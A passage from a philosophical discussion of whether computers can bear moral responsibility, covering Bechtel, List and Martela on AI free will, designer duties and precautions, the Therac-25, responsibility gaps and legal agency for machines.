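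Healthy players began to show a stress response in their skin when they reached for a bad deck, and then mostly switched to the better decks after 15 to 20 cards. They could explain the winning strategy only after about 50 cards. EVR also worked out the strategy, but he never showed the skin response and kept choosing from the bad decks. Bechtel took this as evidence that people need emotion to act on what they know. The experiment can't show that a machine would need emotion, since an engineer might connect knowledge to action in some other way. Still, Bechtel's view had moved closer to Snapper's. In the quoted 1985 reply, he had explained forgiveness without mentioning emotion, but now talk of computers having values seemed ill-founded to him.

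In 2007, Bechtel and his frequent co-author Adele Abrahamsen published *Explaining Human Freedom and Dignity Mechanistically* and *Mental Mechanisms, Autonomous Systems, and Moral Agency*. The first argues that critics of mechanism picture the wrong sort of machine. A vending machine does nothing until somebody puts in a coin, but a living cell is always active because it must take in energy and rebuild its parts or it will fall apart. An animal's brain helps control a body that is already active in this way, so the animal doesn't need an outside stimulus to start moving.

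Bechtel's *Mental Mechanisms* (2008) has a chapter on active mechanisms, followed by one on freedom and dignity. The second chapter covers much of the same material as the lecture and adds a section on "autonomous adaptive agents". In *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*, Bechtel and Bich (2023) emphasise that organisms maintain themselves and must control their mechanisms so that each works when needed.

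Self-maintenance explains better than programming why a goal belongs to the system that has it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will die if it keeps failing to reach it, so it has something at stake. The mechanical medic gets its power from a wall socket and its repairs from technicians, and if it fails, its patients suffer.

If responsibility requires self-maintenance, responsible computers will be much harder to build than the 1985 argument suggests. But Bechtel and Abrahamsen set out to explain how freedom can arise in living things, which doesn't rule out its arising in other ways. Bechtel said in the lecture that nobody could yet specify what kind of complexity a responsible agent needs, though he observed that people had not yet built any artifact that they held responsible.

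### Free will in language-model agents

Some philosophers now defend a less demanding idea of free will, which machines could satisfy without being alive. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions: the system must act on beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. List tests for these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour treats it as meeting them.

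The second condition seems to rule out any computer that runs a deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A chess computer's exact physical state may allow only one next move. But the description "it wants to win and believes that its queen is in danger" fits many physical states, which may lead to different moves. So the computer has alternatives at the level of beliefs and goals. By the same reasoning, a roulette wheel described only as spinning fast has alternatives too, but List's other conditions exclude it because it has no beliefs or goals.

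If the computer's beliefs and goals leave two moves open, something at a lower level still settles which one it makes. The choice then looks like the random events that Bechtel thought could not make anyone responsible. List can answer that a further mental state, such as an intention to move the queen, controls the move. That explains how the computer controls what it does, but it makes having alternatives seem less important to responsibility.

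In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applies the ideas of Dennett and List to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to act. He concludes that such agents can have "functional" free will, meaning that they meet the three conditions when judged by their behavior. Neuroscience News reports that he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone. Voyager is the stronger evidence because people can observe what it does, while Spitenik has whatever abilities its description gives it.

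If a programmed machine had functional free will, it would be wrong to complain that it never really chooses. But functional free will alone wouldn't make the machine a fitting target of blame, since an agent might choose between building a house and burning one down without understanding why burning it would be wrong. Aalto University announced Martela's study under the headline *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, followed by "we need to give it a moral compass". Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, also defends compatibilist free will for language models, but treats responsiveness to reasons and alignment with values as important to moral responsibility. Bechtel's mechanical decision maker would need at least responsiveness to reasons if criticising it is to be more than reporting a fault.

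## What the designers and users still answer for

Bechtel thought that even if computers could be responsible for their decisions, humans would still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility". Coleman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that humans may not be responsible for the computers' decisions. If Snapper's mechanical medic met Bechtel's conditions and sent a sick patient home, the medic would be responsible for that decision. The engineers would be responsible for how they trained and tested it, and the hospital for giving it the job.

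The quoted phrase covers only preparation, so assigning the hospital a share of the responsibility extends it. But Coleman lists Bechtel among several writers, including Moor, who agree that people cannot responsibly hand over all responsibility to computers.

People already divide responsibility this way for human professionals. A medical school that gives a degree to an incompetent surgeon has done something wrong even if the surgeon never harms anyone. If the surgeon does harm a patient, the school's failure doesn't automatically excuse the surgeon. Coleman mentions a proposal to train, certify and assess computers much as we do people who are about to take on responsibility.

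### Drunk drivers and parents

In a note to the 1996 essay, Bechtel discusses the philosopher Larry May's suggestion that designers might be responsible if they knowingly build machines whose behaviour they can't foresee. May compared them to drunk people, who behave in ways that are hard to predict but whom we still hold responsible for getting drunk.

Bechtel replied that people build these machines because they expect good results, such as better solutions to problems than humans can find. He thought designers are more like parents, who hope their children will do good but know that some children will cause great harm. We don't hold parents morally responsible for what their adult children do if the parents did their best to bring them up properly. Bechtel concluded that we shouldn't hold designers responsible for their machines' actions either, if the designers have "taken due precautions".

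The expected benefits distinguish designers from drinkers less clearly than Bechtel suggests. Someone who gives a friend the car keys before drinking may become as unpredictable as a drunk driver but has done nothing wrong, whereas the drunk driver is to blame for not taking that easy precaution. May's comparison therefore raises the same question as Bechtel's about what precautions the designer should have taken.

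Bechtel's comparison also depends on the children being adults. If a five-year-old throws a stone through a window, the parents can't excuse themselves by saying the child made the decision. An adult child is responsible in their own right, which is a large part of why we excuse the parents. A machine can be unpredictable without having the beliefs and desires that Bechtel required, and its designers would then be more like the parents of the five-year-old. Companies would also have a reason to claim that their machines were responsible in their own right.

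### How far a developer resembles a parent

Parents don't usually raise children to sell their services, but a company may earn money every time somebody uses its machine. That makes it fairer for the company to pay for some of the harm the machine causes, though it doesn't show that the company deserves blame. Blame depends more on what the company knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that a firm selling a risk-assessment system to courts is responsible for the ethical effects of the system's biases there, because the firm knows what design choices it made and, by selling the system for that purpose, takes on an obligation to understand the decisions involved.

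Developers also have more control than parents do. Trystan Goetze (2022) points out in *Mind the Gap* that developers choose the training data, set the rewards, adjust the learning process and judge when training is complete. Parents can choose a school, but they can't choose everything a child learns from or rehearse the same emergency a thousand times before the child leaves home. Developers can test a machine this way, although users may still use it in ways that nobody tested.

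Copying a system makes a mistake in preparing it much more serious. Suppose a medical system has a fault that harms one patient in 10,000. In a hospital that sees 100 patients a day, the fault would harm someone about once every 100 days. If 1,000 such hospitals used copies of the system, it would harm about ten people a day. A developer should therefore test the system more thoroughly than a parent could test a child.

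Unlike the parents of an adult child, a developer that runs the system on its own computers can also withdraw or correct every copy, so its duties continue after release. If the developer lets other people download the system, it may not be able to recall those copies, which is a reason to take more care before release.

### What precautions are due

Bechtel's note does not define "due precautions". Doing one's best isn't enough, since an incompetent company's best may be very poor. A better starting point is Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence, which Wein discusses. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

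*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a $50,000 test would remove a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so the developer should pay for the test. Hand acknowledged that people can rarely estimate these quantities well. The probability is especially hard to estimate for a machine whose behaviour its designers can't foresee, so they may first have to pay to find out how likely it is to fail. Following industry custom isn't always enough. Wein cites a case in which a court found a ship unseaworthy because it lacked the best available technology, even though its owners had followed custom.

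The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation treatment machine, shows that many precautions can fail together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor investigation of accident reports. One operator had become used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, and didn't notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. Better testing before the sale would have addressed only some of these failures.

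The precautions also depend on a person's role. Coleman describes an account of expert systems in which the specialists who supply the knowledge must explain its limits. A physician who consults the system should evaluate its advice critically, but a user without medical training can't and has to rely more on the system's explanations. If a hospital forces physicians to follow the advice whatever they think of it, they become less responsible for the result.

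### Whether blaming the machine protects people

Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that computers were making it harder to hold people to account, and she identified four barriers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies them to machine learning. First, so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who caused a failure. Second, developers treat bugs as unavoidable. Third, companies claim ownership of software while using its terms of service to deny liability. Fourth, people blame the computer, which hides those who should answer for the harm.

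Blaming a computer can hide people's mistakes even when the computer really is responsible. Bechtel could reply that such a computer isn't a scapegoat, because a scapegoat is innocent. But Coleman observes that people who assume only one party can be responsible have no reason to investigate further once they have blamed the computer. A hospital could truthfully say that its medic made a bad decision without mentioning that the hospital had ignored earlier complaints.

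According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Johnson holds that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She thinks they matter morally because their makers' intentions shape how they respond to inputs. Content-moderation software, for instance, reflects its developers' and clients' ideas about what people should be able to read. Johnson thinks we should evaluate the designer, the machine and the user together. She argues that if we treat the machine as an independent agent, we overlook the people who built it and use it.

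Johnson argues in part that computers lack mental states, which Bechtel would dispute for the machines he had in mind. Makers' influence on a machine doesn't settle that dispute, because pupils become agents even though teachers shape their aims. Johnson's concern about losing sight of the makers doesn't depend on whether machines have minds, and it is harder for Bechtel to answer.

His best reply is that several parties can be responsible at once. Coleman quotes John Ladd making this point about people, and the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others are also responsible. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither is less guilty because of the other. Similarly, the medic could be fully to blame for a careless decision and the hospital fully to blame for ignoring the complaints.

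So blaming the machine is compatible with blaming people, but people won't necessarily do both. Coleman notes that when several parties are responsible, people often consider each one less responsible. Nissenbaum's remedy was to presume that someone is accountable unless a careful inquiry finds that the malfunction was nobody's fault. Bechtel could accept a similar rule and require an inquiry into the people involved even when the machine is clearly at fault.

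People higher up the chain can escape blame even when no one blames the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the public instead blames the nearest human operator, such as a pilot, who had little control over the system.

### A gap or an abundance of responsibility

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Goetze explains the problem using two common conditions for blame: the person controlled what happened, and they knew, or should have known, that it could happen. A learning machine does much of its own programming, so its developers may lose control of its behaviour before anyone uses it. They may also be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Goetze imagines a military drone that mistakes a village for an enemy compound and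 kills a girl talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The programmer may never have imagined the situation, and the commander may have had no reason to expect the mistake.

Bechtel's view could fill this gap if the drone were responsible. But unpredictability alone doesn't make it responsible, so there could be a long period when machines are too unpredictable for us to blame their makers but still too limited to be blamed themselves. Even then, unpredictability wouldn't excuse everyone, since a commander who knows that a drone may behave unpredictably can decide not to send it over a village.

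Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He focuses on answerability, which means owing others an explanation or justification. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver may only be able to tell the family that he did his best, but it would be disrespectful to walk away as if the accident had nothing to do with him.

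In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road is clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. But it would be impractical to hold all of them to account and arbitrary to choose only some.

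Kiener and Matthias could both be right about this crash, because many people may owe an explanation even when nobody deserves blame. Kiener thinks a fair system of answerability might leave no need for blame unless an inquiry finds fault. This seems reasonable, since wanting someone to blame doesn't make anyone guilty. But his causal condition is too narrow for preventing future accidents. In another version of the case, Dan's settings cause the crash, but Carol's faulty backup system would have caused it otherwise. Kiener says Carol isn't answerable because her system didn't contribute, yet investigators should want to hear from her before the backup fails somewhere else.

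Answerability also corrects Bechtel's comparison with parents. Goetze notes that when an adult child commits a violent crime, we may expect the parents to apologise, explain or show something like remorse. It would seem wrong for them just to blame their child, unless they were estranged from the child. Goetze argues that developers likewise have a duty to make amends and help victims understand what happened, even when they aren't to blame. Bechtel could accept this, since he excused careful designers from moral responsibility for what their machines do, but not from every duty afterwards.

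Matthias has since emphasised a different obstacle. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". Better theories of responsibility won't help much if the people responsible can refuse to be held to account.

### Wein's legal agents

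In 1992, Wein proposed that the law should treat some machines as agents with duties but no rights, and that some could even count as independent contractors. An employer generally has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, but someone who hires an independent contractor often doesn't have to pay for harm the contractor does. Wein pointed out that a machine's designers might have been careful even though its decision in a particular case would count as negligent. A victim would then need to be able to sue the machine itself.

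Wein also described a case in which treating a computer as an agent increased its owner's liability. A driver let his insurance lapse, killed a pedestrian, and then sent the overdue payment and asked the company to restore his cover retroactively. The company knew about the death, but nobody had programmed its computer for such a situation, and the computer sent a notice restoring the policy. The court held the company to the notice, although a similar decision by a human agent might not have bound it.

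None of this settles whether a machine deserves blame. Wein's argument for legal duties relied on the philosopher John Dewey's view that a legal person is whatever the law gives rights and duties to. Lawmakers could give duties to a machine with no beliefs, just as they can make a blameless owner pay. Treating machines as independent contractors could leave victims with nobody able to pay them and give owners less reason to take precautions. Compulsory insurance, which Snapper had proposed, would ensure that victims were paid, and it could encourage precautions if insurers charged careless owners more.
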